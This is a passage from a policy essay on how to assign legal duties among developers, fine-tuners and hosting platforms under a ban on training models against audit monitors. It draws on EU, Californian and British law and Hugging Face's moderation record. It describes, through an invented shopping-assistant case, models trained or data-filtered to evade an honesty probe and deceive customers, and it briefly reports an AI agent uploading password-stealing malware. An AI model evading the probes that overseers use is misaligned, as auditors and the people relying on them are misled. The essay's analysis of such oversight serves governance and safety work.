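A prohibition still creates some work for the company. The company has to learn that the rule exists, and a careful company will keep its training settings and a list of its data, both of which it already has, in case an auditor asks for them.

Williams and colleagues would start with upstream developers, for whom they expect rules will be necessary. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level, and until then they favour voluntary guidance. Much of their caution concerns the burden of testing and reporting, which a ban on a single practice mostly avoids. They are also concerned about the large number of people who modify models, and this concern applies equally to a ban.

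They also discuss clarifying how tort law, the law of civil wrongs, applies to people who modify models. The six-person company might already be liable if it told retailers that the low score showed its assistant was honest, since it knew how it had obtained the score. But such a claim depends on what the company told a particular customer, so it would not help the shoppers the assistant misled, and it would be weak against someone who uploaded the model without comment.

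### The European rule on modified models

Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The EU's one-third rule for fine-tuners treats using more than a third of the original training computation as an indication of such a change.

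If a fine-tuner cannot know or estimate how much computation the original training took, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. This is one third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. The thresholds are based on the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk and the 10^23 at which the Commission generally regards a model that generates text or images as general-purpose.

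A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the changes it made and the new data it used. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, that enforcement has included fines.

The shopping assistant shows how far this rule is from ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose its base model has 8 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the original training took

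6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

and one third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. The company has 20,000 sales conversations of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them five times, for a total of 100 million tokens. Its fine-tuning takes

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 operations.

This is 50,000 times less than the threshold. The number of parameters cancels out because it appears in both calculations. To become a provider, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. If it did not know the original figure and used the fixed threshold instead, it would still fall short by a factor of about 7,000.

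The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most people who build on existing models would escape the duties of a provider. The amount of computation is a reasonable guide to whether someone has made a substantially more capable model, but a poor one to whether they have trained it against a monitor, because that depends on what the training rewarded. A company above the threshold could still train against a monitor, as long as it documented the modification.

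The exemption for free and open-source models could remove most of even that documentation, although the European Commission says exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A fine-tuner above the threshold that released its model for free under Apache 2.0 might therefore have to publish a summary of its sales conversations without having to tell anyone how it had used the probe.

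### California's lines for derivatives

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, also used computation to divide responsibility between the original developer and the fine-tuner. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an amendment under which a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computation used to train the original. Mowshowitz wanted the wording to make clear that additional training in the style of the original run would count towards the 25%.

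Legislators later replaced the percentage with a fixed amount. Under the version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains that copies fine-tuned with less computation counted as derivatives of the original. A person who made such a derivative was not a developer under the bill and had no duties. The original developer could not make a covered model or its derivative available to the public if that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

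A fixed amount is easier to apply, because fine-tuners need to know only how much computation they used themselves. A percentage adjusts to the size of the original model, but it depends on a number that the developer may keep secret. For the shopping assistant, the choice hardly matters:

| Rule | Threshold for a model that took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train | How many times larger than the company's fine-tuning |
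|---|---|---|
| EU, original computation known | 2.4 × 10^23 | 50,000 |
| EU, original computation unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 7,000 |
| SB 1047, earlier draft (25%) | 1.8 × 10^23 | 37,500 |
| SB 1047, later text | 3 × 10^25 | 6.25 million |

The Californian figures give only a sense of scale. The later version of the bill applied to derivatives of models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, so it would not have covered an 8-billion-parameter model.

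To reach the six-person company, the EU would have to lower its threshold from one third of the original computation to less than one 150,000th. The rule would then also cover a school that fine-tuned the model on its timetable and a novelist who fine-tuned it on her own books. Nearly every fine-tuner in Europe would have to prepare documents, and it would be hard to pick out the few who had trained against a monitor.

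### A British offence with no size threshold

The UK has taken a different approach to people who adapt AI models to create images of child sexual abuse. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines the offence by what a person does and for what use, with no minimum amount of computation. It forbids making or adapting a thing to create such images or make them easier to create. It also forbids possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights or a website that runs the model.

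Someone who fine-tunes an image model on a home computer can commit this offence as easily as a company with a data centre. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. The developer of a general image model seems to fall outside the offence, even if the model can produce illegal images, because the developer didn't make it for that use.

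The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence of making or possessing an image generator was still not in force in late August. *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now*, a guide by the law firm DWF, describes a first group of provisions that the government brought into force on 29 June. That group did not include the offence.

A related offence, covering "nudification" tools that create fake intimate images of real people, took effect on 29 June. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person who makes, adapts or supplies such a tool faces up to three years in prison, but the offence does not cover possession. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to create images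 without consent. In October the Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), so ordinary police forces will enforce a law about how people build and adapt software.

The image-generator offence has several defences. A person who received a generator without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person accused of possessing or supplying one also has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom when it carries out its online safety functions. Internet services commit no offence if they merely transmit a file or store it briefly for technical reasons. A service that hosts a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what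 the file was when it arrived and removes it promptly once it finds out.

A ban on training against audit monitors could borrow this structure. It could forbid anyone from adapting a model using a protected monitor's verdicts, or from supplying a model they know was adapted that way. It would need no computing threshold and would cover the six-person company from its first training run.

The British offence has some advantages over a ban on training against monitors. Almost everyone knows that images of child abuse are illegal, whereas few small companies will have heard of an audit monitor. Police can often recognise an illegal image generator from what it produces, but a model that evades a probe may produce the same text as one that does not. An image of child abuse is also harmful even if its maker never shows it to anyone, which helps to justify punishing possession. A model that evades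 a probe misleads people only when someone relies on the probe's reading, so there is little reason to punish people for having a copy.

### Too many people to find

Williams and colleagues describe downstream developers as a growing global group, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and doubt that a single approach could suit every developer. Many people who upload models use pseudonyms, and many live outside any given regulator's jurisdiction, so no regulator could inspect them all.

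The law routinely binds more people than anyone can inspect. Tax law applies to every plumber and tutor who takes cash, and tax offices check only some of them. The authority needs to reach only those with a reason to break the rule, and for audit monitors these are mainly people with something to sell. The six-person company trained against the probe because retailers wanted a low score, and to deal with retailers it needed a name, a bank account and a contract. An anonymous hobbyist usually gains nothing from a low score.

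There are exceptions. Someone who wanted a deceptive model to spread could train it to evade the probe and upload it under a false name, knowing that others would trust the probe's reading. For some people, a model's popularity could also be reward enough. A ban on fine-tuners would have almost no practical effect on these people unless someone else could identify who was behind the account.

Even for identifiable companies, the ban depends heavily on how often the authority catches a breach. Suppose that evading the probe earns the company $50,000 in extra sales. If the authority catches one breach in a hundred, a fine would have to exceed

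$50,000 ÷ 0.01 = $5 million

before breaking the rule became a bad bet. A company with annual revenue of $600,000 could not pay that. It would go bankrupt, and its owners could start again under another name. If the authority caught one breach in five, a fine of just over $250,000 would be enough. Raising the fine cannot make up for a very low rate of detection when the company has little to lose.

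Other penalties might work better on small companies. An authority could order the company to withdraw the assistant and tell its customers why, so the company would lose the sales it had hoped to win. The British rule on directors would also help, because a person cannot escape a conviction by closing a company. Prison would be too harsh for a director whose company's assistant exaggerates shoe shortages, but a temporary ban on running a company might not be.

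### Fine-tuners who do not know what an audit measures

A fine-tuner can leave a monitor out of its training only if it knows the monitor is there. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers may lack the access or information to identify the risks of their own modifications. Small companies also rely on data and software that others prepared, so they may train against a monitor without knowing it.

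Suppose the six-person company had never heard of the probe and bought a set of "high-quality" sales conversations from a vendor that had used the published probe to discard every conversation that scored high. Once the company trains on this set, the probe stops flagging its assistant. The monitor has shaped what the assistant learned, but nobody at the company could have told this from the data. Or the company might download a training program with an optional "honesty reward" and turn it on with good intentions, not realising that the reward is the regulator's probe, renamed.

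The law could respond with a knowledge requirement. One version would punish only those who actually knew they were training against an audit monitor. That would protect the companies in both examples, but it would reward companies that avoided asking questions. The British defence is narrower, because the accused must have had no reason to suspect. The company that bought the conversations would probably be safe under this standard, unless the vendor had advertised them as certain to pass the probe. The company that switched on the honesty reward would have a weaker case if the program's documentation explained where the reward came from.

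British law gives this defence to people who possess or supply an image generator, but not to those who make or adapt one, perhaps because a person can hardly adapt a model for a criminal use without realising it. But people can easily train against a monitor by accident, as Google did, so a rule against such training should give fine-tuners the defence too.

The defence for nudification tools offers another model, since it depends on whether the maker took all reasonable steps. For a six-person company, reasonable steps might mean reading the documentation for its data and software and asking the vendor how it selected the conversations. A large company could reasonably do more, such as searching its training code for protected monitors. Unlike a fixed duty to test, this standard would rise with a company's resources, but it would leave small companies less certain of what the law expects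 unless the regulator published examples.

A public register would make any of these standards fairer. The regulator could list the monitors that the ban protects, briefly describe what each one measures, and warn that training on their scores is forbidden. A company that trained against a listed probe could not easily claim ignorance, while one that trained against an obscure, unlisted probe would not have violated the ban. The register would not settle how much an authority must prove about a company's state of mind.

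### Research that needs to break the rule

Researchers find out whether a monitor works by trying to defeat it. Some of the best evidence about probes, including the results from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, comes from training models against them. Penalties for training against audit monitors could stop similar experiments on the monitors that regulators use. Auditors would then know less about when their tools fail, while companies willing to break the law could keep studying those failures in private.

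The UK faced this problem with its laws on abuse images. Anyone who tested whether a model could create such images risked committing a crime if it did. On 12 November, the minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that developers could not tell when safeguards failed or whether their fixes worked. On 27 November, a speaker in the House of Lords warned that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

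The government responded with a plan to authorise particular testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported in November 2025 that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to check models before release. The final *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister create defences for people the minister has authorised to test technology, including defences to the image-generator offence. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees to recover costs. This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it does not protect testers until the minister makes the regulations.

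Prior authorisation makes sense for abuse images, because even a careful test can create illegal material, and few people should be handling it. It would suit research on probes poorly. A graduate student with one rented chip can run a useful experiment in a weekend, producing a model that lies about shoes without the probe detecting it. If the student first had to apply to a government office and pay a fee, most such experiments would never happen. Large companies would get authorisation, but independent researchers, who have less reason to make the monitors or the models look good, would drop out.

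A general exemption would suit this research better. It would let anyone train against a protected monitor for research, as long as they did not use the resulting model to serve customers and told everyone who received a copy how it had been trained. Researchers need to share such models so that others can check their results. A clear label removes most of the danger, because a retailer that reads "trained to evade the regulator's probe" will not be reassured by a low score from that probe. Anyone who later removed the label and sold the model would know how it had been trained.

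Companies would try to abuse the exemption, some by describing all their fine-tuning as research. But the condition about customers applies whatever a company calls its work. The six-person company could experiment on its assistant indefinitely, but would lose the exemption once it offered the result to a retailer. Lawmakers could also ask researchers to report serious weaknesses to the auditor before publishing them, as security researchers often do with software flaws. It is less clear what should happen when a weakness has no fix, because the auditor might then want to keep it secret.

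### Binding only those who distribute or deploy

A legislator could go further than an exemption and apply the duty only when a model reaches other people. Training a model against a probe on a private machine deceives nobody. The harm begins when the fine-tuner sells the model, uploads it, or deploys it to customers, because other people might then trust the probe's reading. Hobbyists, students and companies that abandon an experiment would be outside the law without needing an exemption.

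Such a rule needs a careful definition of deployment. SB 1047's restriction on releasing risky models covered commercial and public use, and Foley & Lardner found it unclear what this would mean for companies that used their models in-house. The European Commission uses a broader definition. It counts a model as placed on the market when the model first becomes available in the EU through a download, an online service or an app. It also counts internal use that is essential to a product or service for other people, or that affects people's rights. By this standard, a shop that ran the deceptive assistant on its own website would have deployed it, even if the file never left its computers.

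The rule would also have to deal with people who pass a model on. A firm that downloads the assistant from the six-person company and tunes it for its own catalogue has not trained it against any monitor, but it is distributing a model that evades the probe. With a knowledge requirement, the firm would be liable only if it knew or had cause to suspect that the model evades the probe. The six-person company would remain liable for the original breach, however many firms later passed the model on.

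This limit on the duty suits small fine-tuners better than the largest developers. A frontier company might use a model internally to write code or run experiments for months before releasing it, and a model that had learned to evade monitors could do serious damage in that time. For those companies, the ban should apply from the moment of training.

Someone who anonymously uploads a model trained to evade the probe would breach even this narrow rule. The authority would have only a user name and a file. The platform might have the person's email address or payment record, but no one else would.

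## The case for binding the hosting platform

The hosting platform holds the file as well as an anonymous uploader's contact or payment details. It can take the file down, refuse to host it until the uploader answers questions, or test it before anyone downloads it. The original developer can do none of this, and an authority can do it only with the platform's help.

The argument for binding platforms is that a few websites distribute most of the models fine-tuners share, while a ban on fine-tuners has to reach thousands of people. In the invented case, the platform has an account for the six-person company, a page for the assistant and, if users had to sign in to download it, a list of who did.

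A law could require only light duties of the platform, such as removing a model when someone reports it with good evidence. A stricter law could have the platform collect a declaration from each uploader and a record of which model the new one came from. The most demanding law would require the platform to test every upload.

### Hugging Face, its rules and its prospective owner

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) counted more than 300,000 models on Hugging Face in August 2023. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) counted over 2.9 million by July 2026, along with 1.5 million "Spaces", demos that let people run a model in their browser. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that a security researcher who scanned the site on 26 November found 3,273,389 public models. The collection is therefore growing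 by roughly 2,000 to 3,000 models a day.

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it faced its first big controversy in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and uploaded the result as GPT-4chan. The company's chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without its one-click demo, but staff later blocked access completely. Gorwa and Veale quote the staff's explanation that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research. A platform would have the same difficulty with models that researchers train to evade a probe and then share so that others can check the results.

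Hugging Face has since written a policy and revised it several times. Under the 2023 version, staff would consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. "Origin" is broad enough to include training against an audit monitor. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, notes that Hugging Face can also restrict models case by case when they fall outside the listed categories. So the company could probably already remove models trained against monitors without any new law, if it knew which ones they were.

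Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). The sale has not closed, and on 4 December it was still awaiting regulatory clearance (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will remain open to everyone and that users won't need Nvidia's chips (Yildirim, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*, 2026).

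If the sale closes, Nvidia, which publishes its own open models, will own the largest hosting platform. An authority could then collect almost any fine it imposed. But binding the platform would put Nvidia in charge of removing its competitors' models, which is a good reason to let the platform decide as little as possible.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a photograph

Gorwa and Veale explain why a moderator can't judge a model by looking at it, as they usually can with a photograph. Models contain content memorised in training; researchers have found that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models can also combine facts from several sources into a statement that none of the sources contained. Nobody can find such material by looking at the model file, and it may be discovered only after many people have used the model.

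Models, like most tools, have both good and bad uses. A moderator could judge a model by what the uploader intended, what people have actually done with it, or what it might be able to do. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intentions are the easiest to check, because uploaders often state them on the model's page. Checking how people use a model would require the platform to monitor activity outside its own site, and judging what a model might do would require staff with enough expertise to predict misuse.

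The shopping assistant would probably pass any of these checks. Its page describes it as a shopping assistant, shops use it to sell shoes, and many other models can do everything it can. An alert moderator might catch it lying about stock, but that wouldn't show that the company had trained it against a probe. The model file contains no record of its training, so a platform can act on the breach only if someone else reports it.

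### Removal after notice

Under a notice rule, the platform waits for a report, checks it and removes the model if the report is right. This takes little work, since the platform examines only the models that people complain about. It would catch few breaches, though, because a customer who notices the assistant lying cannot see how the company trained it. Useful notices would come mainly from an authority that had already obtained the training records.

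Hugging Face can act quickly when a file is plainly malicious. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found an AI agent uploading programs that stole passwords and keys and were disguised as models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The uploader had still returned under a new name about five hours after the first upload.

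Hugging Face has been less consistent with models whose harm depends on how people use them. For Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (July 2025), journalists sent the company links to models made to produce sexual images of celebrities. It removed some, left others online and did not ban the people who had uploaded most of the models. A spokesperson said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it.

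*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a similar pattern in November 2026 among models marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. In October, the company took down a version of the open model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". But the same uploader still offered another version with its safeguards removed, and other accounts offered models described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not explain why it took down one model and left the others.

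Those uploaders announced what their models were for. A company that had trained its assistant to evade a probe would keep quiet about it, so moderators would have even less evidence.

Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation* page. A public report would help firms thinking of downloading the assistant, but it would also warn the six-person company, which could delete its training records before the authority asked for them. The authority would therefore need a private way to send notices, and it would also want the platform to alert everyone who had already downloaded the model.

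### Declarations and records of descent

A platform could ask each uploader whether a protected monitor's scores had influenced the training, the data selection or the choice of which version to publish. Most uploaders could answer in a minute. A company that had switched on an "honesty reward" without knowing where it came from would need longer because it would have to find out, and getting companies to do so is much of the reason for asking.

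Dishonest uploaders would answer no. The image-model site Civitai relied on its users' honesty in 2023, when a moderator reviewed new images from a model if it was marked as depicting a real person or a minor. Gorwa and Veale thought people making abusive images were unlikely to volunteer for that review. A false declaration would still be of some use if an investigation later uncovered the forbidden training, because the company could not claim it didn't know about the rule.

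The platform could also require uploaders to name the model they started from. If an authority established that the six-person company had broken the ban, the platform could use these records to identify and warn the firm that tuned the assistant for its own catalogue, and anyone who built on that firm's version. Without the records, the authority would have to search more than three million models.

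Platforms can check these records better than they can check a declaration about training. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a derivative's parameters closely match its parent's, while those of two separately trained models do not. Many uploads are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that contain only the changes to a base model. A LoRA is useless without its base, so the uploader has a strong reason to name the base correctly. Merging several models or retraining one heavily makes the match harder to recognise.

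The aftermath of a ban on Civitai shows what such records could do. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove models made to depict real people, and it deleted at least 50,000. Users had already organised to save copies, and in July 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that many of the models were now on Hugging Face. They had names like "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity. People found them through a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, old address or hash.

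A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one parameter produces a completely different one. Civitai's archivists used hashes to find banned models, and Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to block them. Platforms could share a list of hashes to keep a removed model from reappearing elsewhere, which would take very little computation. Uploaders would soon learn to alter the files slightly, and platforms would then have to compare the models' parameters directly, which takes more computation but would still expose a lightly edited copy.

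### Testing every upload

Platforms can already inspect files on this scale. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to the *Hugging Face* page maintained by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The independent scan that Faisal reported covered every public model on the site and found five that carried hidden malware or malicious instructions. People had downloaded those models 2,428 times. These scans look for things hidden in a file, but somebody has to run a model to find out how it behaves.

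Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the research group AI Forensics, did this for sexual deepfakes. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the finished image or video, and none checked the user's request. The researchers then gave nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces a single plain request each to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied.

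They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, and an AI classifier labelled 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor.

The researchers checked only a subset of the classifications by hand, and they could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. They studied public image and video tools, so the percentages can't be generalized to the rest of Hugging Face. But testing the nine models took only one prompt each. A platform could run the same test on every image-editing model at upload, and it would have caught seven of the nine.

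Running a probe on every upload would also be affordable. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If a platform tests an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens of sample conversations, the test takes

2 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations.

A chip that performs 10^14 useful operations a second finishes in 160 seconds. At 3,000 uploads of that size a day, the platform would need about 133 hours of chip time, or about six chips running around the clock. That would cost $400 a day at $3 per chip-hour. Larger models would cost more, and a volunteer-run site might struggle to pay, but a company worth $12.9 billion could afford it.

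The shopping assistant would pass the published probe because the company trained it to pass. A platform that relied on this probe would approve the models the ban is aimed at and hold up others that the probe flags by mistake. The platform would need held-out probes, with a different one for each family of models, because a probe works only on the model it was fitted to and its close relatives. Somebody would have to build these probes, keep them secret from millions of users and decide how to handle false alarms.

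### What European and American law would allow

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's content is not liable for that content as long as it does not know the content is illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. Under Article 16, hosting companies must evaluate and respond to reports of illegal content, as Automattic's *EU Notices of Illegal Content* explains. They must also give users reasons for moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*.

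A notice must be precise to give a host the knowledge that makes the host liable. Gorwa and Veale explain that a "diligent economic operator" must be able to recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal or factual examination. A message claiming that a company trained its assistant against a probe would not be precise enough, but a decision by an authority that had seen the training records would be.

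The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store, but it leaves room for narrower orders. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of an unlawful post, as well as equivalent posts if the host doesn't have to make its own assessment. Blocking a list of hashes fits that description well, but running probes on every upload and interpreting the scores probably does not, so the EU would need new legislation to require it. A platform may still screen voluntarily, and it keeps its protection if it does so in good faith.

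It is unclear whether the assistant's file would be illegal content under the Act, which covers information that is illegal in itself or in relation to an activity. If the ban covered supplying a model trained against a monitor, the file would probably qualify. If it covered only the training, a platform could argue that the unlawful act ended before the upload. Lawmakers who want platforms to remove such models should therefore also ban supplying them, as the British law on image generators does.

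Other European rules fit model platforms poorly. The Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale expected Hugging Face to fall below that threshold because relatively few developers use it directly, even when their products reach many people. They also asked whether a platform might be a "distributor" under the draft AI Act. In the final Act, distributors' duties concern high-risk systems, and a shopping assistant is unlikely to be one. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that in July 2026 the Commission was examining the AI Forensics findings and pointed to both Acts. It may soon have to take a position on some of these questions.

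American platforms have much broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and Gorwa and Veale call it a global anomaly because it covers most kinds of content in practically all circumstances. It also overrides conflicting state laws, so if California fined Hugging Face for hosting the assistant, the company would have a strong argument that the fine was invalid. Section 230 does not block federal criminal law, and Congress could write an exception for a new duty. It is also unsettled whether, or how far, Section 230 covers model files, because a court might see a model as a product that does things and not just as information that someone posted.

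Copyright is a major exception to Section 230. A rights holder can ask Hugging Face to remove infringing material, and the uploader can object. If the rights holder does not then start legal action within 14 business days, the material may return, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. A developer whose licence forbade training against monitors could try this procedure against derivatives that broke the licence. Success would depend on whether copyright covers model weights, which Chae and colleagues doubt.

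### Companies that run the training for others

Hugging Face offers fine-tuning as well as hosting. Its AutoTrain product, as Gorwa and Veale describe it, trains a model on a dataset the customer uploads, and the customer writes no code. The company that runs such a service wrote the training objective, so it can easily guarantee that the objective contains no probe. A probe could then influence the training only through the customer's choice of data.

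A service that lets customers supply their own rewards has a harder job. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn high rewards. The customer may calculate those rewards on its own machine and send the service only the numbers. The service can see that one answer about shoes earned 0.9 and another earned 0.2, but it can't tell whether a probe was used to calculate those rewards. To find out, it would have to demand the code that produced them.

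Customers have good reasons not to let the platform's staff inspect their code and training data. The code may show how a company defines a successful sale, and the data may include private messages from its shoppers. A hospital or a law firm could not easily use a service whose staff read everything it uploaded. If the rule required inspection, many customers would rent bare machines and run the training themselves, and the authority would see less than before.

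Some checks reveal much less. A program on the service's computers could search each job for protected probes and report only matches. A linear probe is a list of weights, so the program can test whether a list in the customer's code points in the same direction as a registered probe. Doubling every weight would not disguise a copy, because the direction stays the same. The search would miss a probe that the customer ran elsewhere, or a substitute trained to imitate one.

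The service could also calculate a hash of the code, data and settings for each job and keep only that. If an authority later investigated a customer, it could check the customer's files against the hash. The service would never have to read the files, and the customer could not substitute a cleaned-up version. The law would have to require customers to keep their files, because otherwise they could avoid the check by claiming to have lost them.

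Fine-tuning services also have a weaker claim to legal protection than hosting platforms. The European exemption for hosts covers storing what users provide, and training a model goes well beyond storage. In the US, Section 230 shields a company from liability only for information someone else provided, and a provider includes anyone who helped create the information "in whole or in part". A court could easily decide that a service had helped create the models it trained.

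### Models that go elsewhere or are never uploaded

If the large platforms enforced the ban, some uploaders would leave. When Meta limited its first LLaMA model to researchers in 2023, people soon shared it over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central owner. Gorwa and Veale also describe Shoggoth, a marketplace built on similar technology that explicitly aims to make moderation impossible. Civitai's users could get around its ban without such technology, because Hugging Face accepted the banned material.

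How much this matters depends on what the uploader wants. A person who hopes to spread a deceptive model anonymously can do it over BitTorrent. The six-person company wants retailers to trust its product, and a retailer would be suspicious of a supplier whose software was available only on a file-sharing network. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, made the related point that determined criminals can strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

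The more serious gap is that many models never reach a platform. A shop can run the assistant on its own website, and the six-person company can send the file directly to the retailers that buy it. A duty on the platform would have protected the firms that downloaded the assistant later, but the retailers would still have been deceived.

Platforms also store private models that only the owner's team can open. Testing those would amount to searching a company's files without grounds for suspicion. But if the law exempted private models, a company could avoid testing by keeping the assistant in a private repository and giving each customer a password.

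### Removing too much, and what the platforms want

A platform that faces fines for leaving a model online, but none for removing it, has an incentive to remove anything doubtful. Suppose a free model brings the platform $5 a year and the fine for keeping an unlawful one is $10,000. The platform then expects to lose money by keeping any model it believes has more than a 0.05% chance of being unlawful. A competitor could get the shopping assistant taken down by emailing the platform a plausible complaint.

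GitHub, which stores software and some models, has faced objections after removing code. In 2020, it removed youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained. It restored the program following a public outcry and advice that the complaint was legally wrong, then set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers. In 2021, it removed code that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers, who routinely publish such code once a fix exists, objected strongly. GitHub eventually adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.

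Hugging Face has also removed models on questionable grounds. In 2023, it took down a model that apparently made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. It cited a clause in the underlying software's licence that forbade political activities. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would regard the model as legitimate satire. Their example is a reason not to make platforms enforce every licence term, including vaguely worded bans on training against monitors.

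Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy lets users complain about a decision and, under the Digital Services Act, take an unresolved dispute to an independent settlement body. That helps a company with a product to defend, but a student whose experiment is removed will often not appeal.

Hugging Face accepts some responsibility for what it hosts. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company acknowledged that a host can amplify harm, and said it weighs the tensions in each context and discusses them with its users. But in comments on the EU's reporting rules, Hugging Face (2024) argued that service providers should not have to decide whether something is technically illegal, especially when the definition varies between countries. Platforms have an obvious interest in this position, since every such decision takes staff time and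 exposes them to complaints. Still, the argument is stronger for training against monitors than for most illegal content, because the evidence is in the fine-tuner's training records, which the platform has no right to see.

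## The case for dividing the duty among all three

No single party can carry out the whole duty. The fine-tuner controls the training but may hide what it did, and neither the developer nor the platform can see the training. Supporters of a divided duty conclude that each party should be responsible for the part it controls.

The developer would keep audit monitors out of its own training, test how easily fine-tuning defeats them, and tell fine-tuners which monitors the law protects. The fine-tuner would not train against those monitors and would keep its training records. The platform would collect declarations, record which model each upload came from, and act on an authority's notices. Nobody would have to police anyone else's training, a requirement that made it hard to rely on the developer or the platform alone.

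### Rules for developers first

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for a government to deal with people who modify other organisations' models. It can regulate those people directly, require the upstream developer to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law. A government can combine these options, and each has serious drawbacks.

Regulating fine-tuners directly lets a regulator step in when one of them makes a model more dangerous, whatever the original developer does. But the regulator has to watch many more people, and some of them will ignore the rules if they think enforcement is unlikely. There may also be too few specialists to write and check a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for every modified model. If so, the quality of safety cases would fall.

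Upstream regulation keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on precautions that some already take, such as limiting how much customers can fine-tune. But it gives the regulator no power over a fine-tuner who gets around those precautions, and many of the precautions are impractical for open models. Developers might also respond by forbidding modification or by storing customers' chats for long periods. A developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent company to do. Williams and colleagues suggest closing that loophole by holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the work.

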